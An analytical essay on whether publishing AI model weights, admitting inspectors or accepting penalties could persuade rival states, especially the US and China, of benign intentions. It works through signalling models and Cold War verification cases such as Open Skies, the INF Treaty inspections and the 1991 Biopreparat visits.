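DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American companies keep their best models' weights closed. Anyone, including the US government, can download the Chinese models, run them without a connection to China and look for hidden behaviour. This is more access than a rival could expect from most inspections, so it might seem strongly reassuring.

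Chinese AI companies have good commercial reasons to give their models away. A company behind the leaders can attract developers this way, and some of them may later pay for its cloud services. Foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to China can run the models on their own computers. A hostile Chinese government would also have reason to approve, because free models reduce the income that pays for American research and encourage other countries to depend on Chinese technology.

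Yoder compares the problem of ambiguous motives to an equation with two unknowns. The receiving state can't work out whether the sender's goals are compatible with its own unless it knows how much the sender cares about each issue. His examples are the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of investment abroad. China may have created them to displace the United States and gain leverage over its neighbours, or for economic reasons, in which case they may complement existing institutions.

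A commercial motive can hide a real difference between benign and hostile states. Suppose that without that motive, 50 percent of benign states and 10 percent of hostile ones would let their companies release weights. A release would then raise a rival's trust that the state is benign from 30 to 68 percent. Now suppose that 70 percent of each type would allow a release for commercial reasons alone, and that the rest would decide as before. Then 85 percent of benign states and 73 percent of hostile ones would allow a release, and it would raise trust only from 30 to 33 percent.

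Washington could learn more about Beijing's intentions from releases that don't make commercial sense. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its model weights after taking the lead, it probably published them earlier to catch up. A commercial motive would be less likely if Beijing required companies to keep publishing at a loss, though Beijing might still want to weaken American companies.

Even an unselfish release would reveal only the released model. A hostile China could publish a general-purpose model and keep a version specialised for cyberattacks private. It would be much less willing to publish that version, since American engineers could use it to find and repair the flaws that China planned to exploit. But a benign China might also keep such a model private, because criminals could download it.

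### From a system to a state

B examines an AI system to learn about the state that controls it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would feel safe only if it believed that the powerful systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Both beliefs are hard to check, and the tools for checking the first are still at an early stage.

The system that A chooses to show may not be representative. Suppose B is 40 percent confident that A is benign, and A has declared ten systems. Suppose also that every hostile state has exactly one system built for attack, and that half of hostile states declare it. If A chooses which system to show, B's confidence should stay at 40 percent, because a hostile A will show a harmless one. If B picks three of the declared systems at random, examines them perfectly and finds no attack system, its confidence rises to 44 percent. If it examines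 all ten and finds none, its confidence rises to 57 percent.

B can't raise its trust above 57 percent by examining the ten systems more thoroughly, because the remaining doubt is about systems that aren't on the list. If 90 percent of hostile states left their attack system off the list, a perfect inspection of all ten would raise B's trust only to 43 percent. A modest check that the list is complete could therefore be more useful to B than a closer inspection of the listed systems.

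A could also change a system after B has tested it. Because safety training can be undone with so few resources, Patell and Guest say a state may need to show that a model is still the one its rival examined. B could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and check it again later, but only on the computers that A let B inspect.

A system that never changes can still help build a more dangerous one. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to help develop only successors that keep the same safeguards. They think this would be extremely difficult, and dangerous if developers later needed to correct a model's goals. A well-behaved model can also do research that its owner later uses to design weapons. For example, B might find that the model refuses every request to plan an attack, while A's engineers use its materials research to build better missiles.

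To find systems that A leaves off its list, B has to rely on evidence that A finds hard to conceal. A large secret training programme needs chips, electricity and people, and B can compare A's known chip purchases with the number of chips in A's declared data centres. If 50,000 are missing, B has a reason to ask for another visit. A small team misusing a declared system would leave no such gap.

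## Does openness still reassure if AI may soon make one state dominant?

In the examples so far, being trusted was worth the same to a benign state as to a hostile one. This may be wrong if AI is about to give state A a decisive strategic advantage. If state B trusts A and doesn't attack, A avoids a war whether it is benign or hostile. But a hostile A can also dominate B later, so it has much more to gain from B's trust.

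### A model of a state about to become dominant

Patell and Guest model this situation as a game with three steps:

1. A, which knows whether it is benign or hostile, sends a signal. B knows only how likely each type is.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to take preventive action. If it does, both states bear the cost of the conflict and the game ends.
3. If B holds back, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

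Suppose each state loses 10 in a conflict. If A dominates B, B loses 100, while A gains 100 if it is hostile and nothing if it is benign. If A leaves B alone, both get 0. Without a signal, B can either start a conflict and lose 10 for certain, or hold back and risk losing 100, so it holds back only if it thinks A is at least 90 percent likely to be benign.

A could try to raise B's trust by incurring a sunk cost, for example by letting B's engineers learn its training methods. Suppose B would believe any state that did so. A benign A loses 10 if B attacks, so it will give up as much as 10 to prevent an attack. A hostile A also loses 10 if B attacks, but gains 100 if B holds back, so it will give up as much as 110.

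| Price of the signal | Benign A | Hostile A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pays | Pays |
| 50 | Refuses | Pays |
| 120 | Refuses | Refuses |

No level of sacrifice would be acceptable to a benign A but not to a hostile one. If the sacrifice were 50, only a hostile A would accept it, so B would have reason to distrust a state that did. Spreading the sacrifice over several years doesn't help, because A still makes it whether or not it later attacks.

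Kydd's reassurance game has a different result because a hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up an immediate chance to exploit its rival. In Patell and Guest's game, A can't exploit B until the last step, so a hostile A gives up nothing by behaving well until then.

A large enough prize would also prevent separation in Kydd's game. In the version described earlier, exploiting a trusting rival in the second round was worth 2 to a hostile state. If it is worth *P* instead, a hostile state will refuse to cooperate in the first round only if the stakes are at least *tP*, where *t* is trust. When trust is below one half, a benign state will still cooperate only if the stakes are at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Separation is then possible only if *P* is at most 2/(1 − 2*t*), which is 2.5 when trust is 10 percent and 10 when it is 40 percent.

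When trust is at least one half, a benign state will cooperate whatever the stakes. But if *P* is 100, the stakes must be at least 50 to deter a hostile state. It is hard to think of a first step with stakes that high, other than giving up the future advantage itself.

### Openness that removes the advantage

Suppose A shares enough of its technology for B to keep pace, so that A can no longer become dominant. A then loses 6 in secrets and sales, whether it is benign or hostile. A benign A shares because losing 6 is better than losing 10 in a war. A hostile A would prefer to dominate B, but B will attack if A keeps its systems closed, so a hostile A shares too.

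B learns nothing about A's type, because a benign A and a hostile A would both open their systems. If B thought there was a 40 percent chance that A was benign, it still thinks so. But openness has prevented the war, because B can safely hold back now that even a hostile A can't dominate it.

A needs to give up only part of its advantage. If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is benign, B will hold back once the harm it expects from a hostile A falls from 100 to about 17, because a 60 percent chance of losing 17 is roughly as bad as the certain loss from conflict.

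Sharing technology once may not be enough if A's research is moving faster than B's, because A would soon pull ahead again. A would have to keep sharing, and a hostile B might use what it received to become dominant itself. If these risks raised the cost of openness above 10, even a benign A would keep its systems closed and accept the conflict.

#### Penalties for using the advantage

A could instead tie its hands by agreeing to a penalty that it would suffer only if it used its advantage against B. A penalty of 60 isn't enough, because a hostile A would still gain 40 by dominating B. Patell and Guest show that the penalty must be at least as large as the value of dominance, which is 100 here. Both types will accept a penalty that large, since neither expects to suffer it. B can therefore hold back, but it learns nothing about A's type.

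A can combine a penalty with openness. If sharing technology halves the value of dominance from 100 to 50, a penalty of 60 is enough to restrain a hostile A.

Tied hands can separate the types in the unusual case where a hostile A would lose more by holding back than by fighting now. Suppose a hostile A fears that B will build its own powerful AI if left alone, and that this fear means A loses 15 by holding back. If the penalty for dominating B is 120, a hostile A that accepts it loses 20 by attacking later or 15 by holding back. It would rather refuse the penalty and lose 10 in a war now. A benign A doesn't share this fear, so it accepts the penalty and never incurs it.

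For this to work, the penalty must be at least 110 (the value of dominance plus the cost of conflict), and a hostile A must lose at least as much from restraint as from conflict. B can then trust a state that accepts the penalty but must fight one that refuses. The same fear doesn't make sunk costs informative, because A incurs those even if it never attacks.

### Why today's signals may not restrain a stronger state

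A penalty that looks large today may seem small to A once AI has made it much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose A deposits assets worth 5 percent of its annual income and agrees to lose them if it attacks. If AI then makes its income ten times larger, the deposit will be worth only half a percent of that income.

If A became dominant, it might also no longer need the allies that could otherwise punish it for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest think A would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of growing rich in peace, though probably not enough to make its promises believable on their own.

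Laws written for today's wars may not restrain it either. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2014 would have strengthened Congress's role in decisions about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected by the president to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no human troops and end within a week.

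Inspections face the same problem, because a hostile A may not need an attack plan until it is dominant. B's engineers could study every record of A's flaw-finding system and find nothing suspicious because A had put off planning an attack.

Even if every hostile A had a plan that B could find, B's inspections would have to be extremely reliable to make a hostile A refuse them. Suppose A loses 4 in leaked secrets when it accepts an inspection, and B attacks if it finds a plan or if A refuses. A hostile A that escapes detection later gains 100, so it will accept the inspection unless the chance of detection is above 96 percent. In the earlier example, where trust was worth 10 to both types, the threshold was 40 percent.

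#### Rising states have reason to look friendly

Yoder argues that this difficulty affects rising states in general. A weak state may cooperate because its rivals could stop its rise, and may behave differently once they can't. A hostile rising state therefore has a strong reason to hide its aims, since acting on them too early could keep it from gaining the power it expects. But its rivals most need to know those aims while they can still respond.

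American observers in the early 2000s knew that China might stop cooperating once it was stronger. A rival facing rapid progress in AI might have much less time to hedge than the United States did.

Benign rising states sometimes look suspicious because they let others bear the burden of cooperation. In the late nineteenth century, Britain struggled to judge whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for an open world economy. Even a United States that did might have kept its tariffs high because Britain was already providing access to markets. In AI, a benign state that is catching up might likewise leave its rival to pay for joint safety research, and so look much like a state that doesn't intend to cooperate.

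Yoder observes that growing power makes a state's threats more believable, since a rising state that is willing to fight today will probably be even more willing when it is stronger. Its peaceful gestures are harder to believe because its reasons for making them may disappear as it gains power.

#### A benign state may become hostile

B also has to consider that A's type could change. A new leader may have different aims, and the prospect of dominance may tempt the existing one. In Patell and Guest's model, even if B is certain that A is benign today, it will hold back only if the chance of A turning hostile is no more than what B would lose in a conflict divided by what it would lose by being dominated. Here that ratio is 10 percent. If A had a 3 percent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance of it doing so within five years would be 14 percent. Regular diplomacy could help B notice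 a change, but this would be useful only if B could still respond.

### Chips held abroad and weapons that cannot attack

One way to make a penalty large enough is to put something essential to A's power under another country's control. Patell and Guest suggest that A could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely. If A attacked B, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

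Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit because A could still use them while they were abroad, and so could leave them there indefinitely. If A deposited money, it might wait until it got the money back and then attack. The two states could also agree that A would recover its deposit a fixed time after reaching a particular level of AI capability. This would give B a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate.

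The arrangement fails if A can win without the chips abroad, because it has enough at home or has already used AI to design the weapons it needs. A might also take the chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B, so that A would have to strike the host and B at once.

B would also need to know how many chips A had elsewhere. Brundage warns in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that knowing where chips are isn't enough to tell who controls them, since a data centre in one country may belong to a company or government in another.

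Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for A to dominate B. One option is to build AI systems that can't design new weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. But such abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so A would have to find and suppress them. Even then, as described earlier, A could use the system's ordinary research to design weapons, or keep hidden systems without the same limits.

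Another option is to limit the weapons themselves by using active shields, which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. But A might try to fake an attack to unlock its own shields for a first strike, and B might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. The shields would also have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, or A could attack with its other weapons.

A simpler lock could stop a missile from working inside B's borders. The missile would only have to determine its location, not who started the war. B would still need evidence that A couldn't remove the lock or build unlocked missiles.

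A could also install a mechanism that shut down its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under it, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic shutdown would be much more dangerous, because B could disable A's data centres by forging evidence that A had struck first. But if A kept the power to cancel the shutdown, a hostile A could do so before attacking.

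### How much reassurance does an uncertain rival need?

These remedies look weak partly because the model makes B certain that A will become dominant. Patell and Guest think a real rival would probably be unsure whether dominance was possible, whether A would achieve it and whether A wanted to use it.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage and, if so, a 50 percent chance that A will get one. The chance that A becomes dominant is then 25 percent. If B's trust in A is 40 percent, leaving a 60 percent chance that A is hostile, the chance that a hostile A dominates B is 15 percent. With 100 at risk, B expects to lose 15 by holding back, so it prefers a conflict in which it would lose 10.

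A now has to raise B's trust to only 60 percent instead of 90. If hostile states had attack plans that an inspection might find, a clean result would be enough even if the inspection found only 56 percent of such plans. If B were certain that A would become dominant, the inspection would have to find 93 percent of them.

Sunk costs would still fail to reassure. With a 25 percent chance of dominance, a hostile A would give up as much as 35 to avoid conflict, while a benign A would still give up only 10. So A has to provide evidence that would look different if A were hostile, or limit its own ability to attack.

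B may need even less reassurance if it expects A's advantage to be temporary. A promise that binds A for three years could be enough if B expects to catch up in two. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

#### When openness makes a rival more certain

In an earlier example, a visit raised B's trust in A but also showed B how strong A was, so B stopped cooperating. Openness can do similar harm by making B think A is more likely to become dominant. Suppose A's training records raise B's trust from 40 to 70 percent, but also show that A's AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, so that B now sees a 40 percent chance of dominance instead of 15 percent. B's expected loss from holding back rises from 9 to 12, which is more than it would lose in a conflict.

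Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A should therefore be careful about revealing rapid progress before it can offer B some protection against the result.

Secrecy is also risky because B may overestimate A's progress. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Even with those samples, some American officials resisted the conclusion that their nuclear monopoly had ended. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* doubts that there will be an equivalent way to detect an AI breakthrough. A rival judging secret AI research would have less evidence and could easily overestimate or underestimate its progress.

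### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Whether AI could make one nuclear power dominant over another is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that it probably couldn't. To become dominant, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build an almost perfect defence. The rival could respond with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or nuclear devices smuggled into the other state's cities. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could hide missile submarines in large inland lakes.

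He cites North Korea as evidence that a much stronger state can't easily conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Even with a far larger arsenal, America hasn't been able to force North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how confident an attacker would need to be. A first strike is worthwhile only if:

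*πV* > (1 − *π*)*D* + *I*

*π* is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *V* is the value of success, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the loss from the attack itself. If *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, A must be about 92 percent sure of success. If *D* is 10,000, it must be more than 99 percent sure.

A couldn't test such an attack in advance. If the attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, it would have only a 37 percent chance of succeeding. AI might improve each step, but A would still have to trust its estimate of how well the steps would work together. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make a similar argument in an interview summarised by Rodriguez. They think near-certainty is extremely hard to achieve, though a cyberattack on the networks linking leaders to their weapons might be the most plausible route.

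*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much darker conclusion about AI because it assumes that the winner of the race will dominate completely and the loser won't be able to retaliate. Under that assumption, waiting doesn't protect a state the way it does when both sides have secure nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the assumption doesn't apply to a contest between the United States and China.

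#### The case that AI could make a first strike possible

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

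In his example, a nuclear missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, so the defender can't keep up. Missile defence would become affordable if AI reduced the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars, but that is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would cut the price to 1 million dollars, the same as the missile.

B might also be too slow to adopt the countermeasures that Fearon describes. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), America began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, a rival could find a way to defeat these systems before their owner can replace them.

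Building a system for a first strike would take time too. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* emphasises that armed forces take far longer to test and adopt a technology than researchers take to invent it. B would probably notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors, whatever A chose to disclose. A cyberattack on B's command networks would give much less warning, so openness about cyber systems may reassure B more than openness about spacecraft it can already see.

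A dominant state might still decide not to use its power. The United States didn't try to conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute to ethical and political constraints. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that even a state sure of winning a war could lose a lot by fighting it. A war with China might divert American resources from rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and leave some risk of nuclear retaliation. These potential losses and risks make restraint more likely, but B would have to rely on A's leaders seeing them the same way.

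### The case for threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They say an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They want states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to producing superintelligence. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and become more severe if the project continued.

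Patell and Guest object that this view doesn't consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. The two sides are closer when dominance is certain, since Patell and Guest also think it would be hard to make a promise believable then. They disagree more about a rival that is still unsure whether dominance is coming, because a modest increase in trust might be enough for it to hold back.

That increase would be harder to achieve if B could stop A's project with a cyberattack and lose only 2 by doing so, instead of 10. If B was certain that A would otherwise become dominant, it would then need to be 98 percent sure that A was benign before it held back. If B saw only a 25 percent chance of dominance, it would need to be 92 percent sure.

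Whether China would go that far is uncertain. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If it did, he estimates about a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, which makes the chance about 42 percent for both. He notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese alarm over Mythos in 2026 was about cyberattacks, a much narrower fear than losing nearly all power.

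Delaney also finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. He mentions only one possibility, a built-in rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, much like those Patell and Guest consider, but he thinks Washington may be reluctant to limit itself so severely.

Hendrycks and Khoja still want states to be open with each other, though not to prove good intentions. Inspections would show B how close A was to superintelligence, so that B wouldn't attack out of exaggerated fear. A would also avoid protecting its data centres in ways that B might see as preparation for a race. If A were hostile, it might still accept these terms to avoid sabotage, so B would learn little about A's intentions. If A were benign, it would have to leave its most valuable systems exposed to a rival that might be hostile.

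## What happened when rival states opened weapons programmes to each other?

No government has opened its most powerful AI systems to a rival, so the best evidence about what might happen comes from older weapons programmes. Since 1955, states have opened, or offered to open, missile plants, nuclear test sites and biological laboratories to inspection by rivals. Some of these acts helped end an arms race, while others left the rival as suspicious as before.

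### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The United States had less to lose, because Soviet diplomats could already learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while foreigners could not visit much of the Soviet Union. A hostile United States would also have been glad to make the exchange, since the photographs would have shown its bombers where to find their targets.

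Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower that the plan was a way to spy on the Soviet Union, according to Eisenhower's memoirs. The previous year, Eisenhower had secretly approved the U-2, a spy plane that could take many of the same pictures without Soviet permission. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960.

Even a benign Soviet Union might have refused regular American flights, because its secrecy hid military weakness. Bowen (2021) notes in *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of how American officials judged Soviet signals, that the Soviets had only four operational intercontinental missiles in early 1960, while American intelligence expected them to have between 140 and 200 by 1961. Khrushchev was relying on such missiles to deter an attack, and the flights would have shown how few he had.

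American officials were just as suspicious of Soviet offers. In 1953, Eisenhower said a Soviet withdrawal from Austria would be one sign of good faith. In May 1955, two months before the Geneva summit, Moscow signed a treaty to withdraw, but his administration treated this as a manoeuvre to weaken the American position in Europe. Bowen thinks the signal failed because American officials thought the Soviet leaders lost little by sending it.

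A version of Eisenhower's plan eventually succeeded. According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 27 nations concluded the Open Skies Treaty the year after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The Cold War was over by then, so the treaty's success doesn't show that the same offer could have built trust in 1955.

### Inspectors at Soviet missile plants

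In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to Brookings (2016). It was also the first treaty to allow each country's inspectors onto the other's soil, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes.

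In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31 at 21 American sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a similar but slightly larger missile that the treaty allowed. Inspectors there had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant hidden inside an SS-25 (Moscow Times, 2012).

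In March 1987, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union allow inspections at any time and place. Parts of the Reagan administration had argued for such terms because they were unrealistic and would prevent an agreement, according to an American account in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). Moscow surprised the Americans by agreeing, and was willing to go further than they were, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). The proposal would also have let Soviet inspectors search American commercial laboratories. The final treaty limited inspections to agreed sites.

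#### What the treaty cost Moscow

A hostile Soviet Union would have lost more under the treaty than a benign one. It would have given up a means of threatening Western Europe, and inspectors might have caught it if it tried to keep some missiles back. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, compared with 846 for the United States. The Soviet total included 239 new SS-23s, although Moscow insisted that their range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover.

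But even a hostile Soviet Union would have gained from the treaty, which removed American missiles that could reach Soviet targets very quickly. The Soviet military supported it for that reason, despite objecting to parts of it. Moscow had made the treaty possible in February 1987 by agreeing to negotiate these missiles separately from long-range weapons and missile defence. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser who urged Gorbachev to take that step, implied that the necessary concessions would not affect Soviet security. He also hoped that a bold initiative would limit the damage that resuming nuclear tests would do to the country's image in Europe.

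The inspections were controversial in Moscow. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes an earlier argument over inspections of conventional forces. Gorbachev accepted those inspections in 1986 against the wishes of the General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason" for supporting them.

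#### Did trust come before the inspections?

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev accepted these risks because he had come to trust Reagan when they met in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. If they are right, a leader needs some trust in a rival before admitting its inspectors, so inspections can't simply replace trust.

Records from 1987 support this only in part. After meeting US Secretary of State George Shultz in April, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the conversation had been "good but empty". He had complained to Shultz that the American position amounted to "extortion". In his memoirs, however, he called the same meeting a milestone. Wheeler and colleagues argue that he kept making concessions because he distinguished Reagan, whose motives he thought peaceful, from the hawks in Washington.

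The Reagan administration did not match Gorbachev's concessions, but it did not exploit them either. Its officials avoided boasting about them, did not try to overthrow the Soviet system, and kept negotiating on weapons despite disputes over espionage and human rights. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint was enough to encourage Gorbachev to continue.

American opinion changed too. In Reagan's first term, some officials had seen even Soviet compliance with treaties as a way to disguise cheating, so no inspection result could have reassured them. After the INF negotiations, Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw Soviet acceptance of inspections as a symbol of growing trust. In May 1988, a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan about calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and he replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era" (National Security Archive,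 2008).

### Did Gorbachev's troop cuts convince Washington?

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put total Soviet strength at 5,096,000, so the cut was about 10 percent. If the Soviet Union had been hostile, it would have been weakening its own greatest military advantage in Europe.

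Gorbachev also put his own position at risk. Akhromeyev and much of the Soviet leadership opposed unilateral cuts, and Bowen says that Gorbachev won their consent by outlining his plan without the numbers. The cut astonished the CIA. Douglas MacEachin, who directed its Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee that anyone who had predicted such a large cut a week earlier would have been called crazy.

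The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, met Gorbachev in New York the same day and said he needed time to review the issues. In January 1989, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said Gorbachev was interested in making trouble within the Western alliance and probably thought a peace offensive was the best way to do it. In May, Bush said Moscow would have to earn a new relationship because promises were never enough.

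Some of this caution was reasonable. The Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* notes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's after the cuts. In October 1989, American intelligence confirmed that the Soviet Union was withdrawing forces from Eastern Europe as promised, and that this would significantly weaken its forces there. It added that most of the changes made military sense, so a hostile government might have made them too.

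Allied governments had another reason to be wary. Italian officials complained to an American envoy that they would struggle to maintain defence spending if the public felt less threatened (National Security Archive, 2018). European voters seem to have believed Gorbachev's signal before their governments did.

#### The danger of a leader losing power

Bowen distinguishes between believing a signal and changing one's mind about the state that sent it. He finds that American officials believed the 1988 cuts were a sincere attempt at reassurance because Gorbachev had risked his position to make them. But the same risk made the officials fear that hardliners would remove him and reverse his policies.

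Suppose an American official thought there was a 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union was benign, and that 60 percent of benign governments but only 15 percent of hostile ones would make such a cut. The announcement should have raised the official's estimate to 63 percent. But if there was also a 40 percent chance that hardliners would soon replace Gorbachev, the chance of facing a benign government in the future was only 38 percent. The official could have been persuaded by the signal and still had good reason to be cautious.

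American officials had reacted similarly in 1960, when Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops. They recognised that he was challenging his own military, but they didn't conclude that Soviet intentions had changed.

#### Kydd and Rosato on the same evidence

Kydd applied his theory of reassurance to Gorbachev's policies. In his 2005 book, he called the INF Treaty the first important costly signal that the Soviet Union had become benign. In his account, Moscow's concessions led the West to trust the Soviet Union more.

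Rosato disputes this in *The End of the Cold War*. He finds that each government remained acutely uncertain about the other after the INF Treaty, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the announcement of the troop cuts. In his account, the United States kept competing for security in the last two years of the Cold War, while the Soviet Union stopped because it could no longer afford to compete.

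Reagan's change of tone supports Kydd, and Bush's first year in office supports Rosato. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because trust can rise a lot without becoming certainty. An official whose trust in Moscow rose from 10 to 40 percent would still have been very unsure of Soviet intentions, but might have been willing to negotiate an agreement that had seemed too dangerous before.

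Gorbachev's reforms at home make it harder to tell how much the military concessions achieved. He released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, loosened censorship and let more Soviet Jews emigrate. As explained earlier, domestic reforms can signal foreign intentions with less risk that a rival will exploit them. Shultz later wrote that Sakharov's release, which came a year before the INF Treaty, made an impression on some of Gorbachev's severest critics. The reforms also weakened the Communist Party's control, which a government preparing for a long confrontation would probably have avoided.

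Economic decline gave Moscow another reason to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues agree that Gorbachev might not have won support for his policies if the economy had been stronger, but they don't think the decline left him no choice. They point out that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would probably have been more confrontational.

By September 1991, relations had improved enough for Bush to announce large withdrawals of American nuclear weapons without first negotiating a treaty. Gorbachev responded with matching cuts eight days later, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). The Soviet Union collapsed that December, so there was little time to see whether the two governments could continue this way.

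### A radar and two nuclear tests

In September 1987, Moscow let three Democratic members of the US House of Representatives visit an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

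The visit could have exposed equipment for missile defence, but American satellites had already photographed the location. The visitors took hundreds of pictures and found poor construction. They concluded that the radar was badly suited to directing a missile defence and was not yet a violation because it was unfinished. The Reagan administration continued to call the radar a violation because of where it stood and which way it faced.

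In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and Moscow agreed to dismantle it. The visitors may have been right that the radar was not much use for missile defence, but they had been too generous in judging whether it complied with the treaty. Their visit helped to show what the building could do, but did not settle whether the treaty allowed it.

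In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure the power of one of its underground nuclear explosions, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington had accused Moscow of probably exceeding that limit. American scientists used a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was.

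Letting a rival measure a nuclear test would have been risky for a state that had been cheating. Once the rival knew the true size of one explosion, it could compare the tremors from that test with those from earlier tests at the same site and estimate the size of the earlier tests more accurately. An honest state risked much less, because the rival's scientists could measure the blast without examining the bomb's design.

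The experiment helped the two governments agree on new measurement rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiment gave them a method both understood for settling a dispute that had lasted for years, but it did not show what either country planned to do with its nuclear weapons.

### What did the biological visits of 1991 reveal?

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the organisation's work.

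In January 1991, Moscow let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. A hostile state risked a great deal by allowing such a visit, but refusing would have made the defector Vladimir Pasechnik's account more believable. Moscow also had time to prepare. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that staff cleaned the laboratories, rehearsed cover stories and used up the visitors' time with long speeches and meals.

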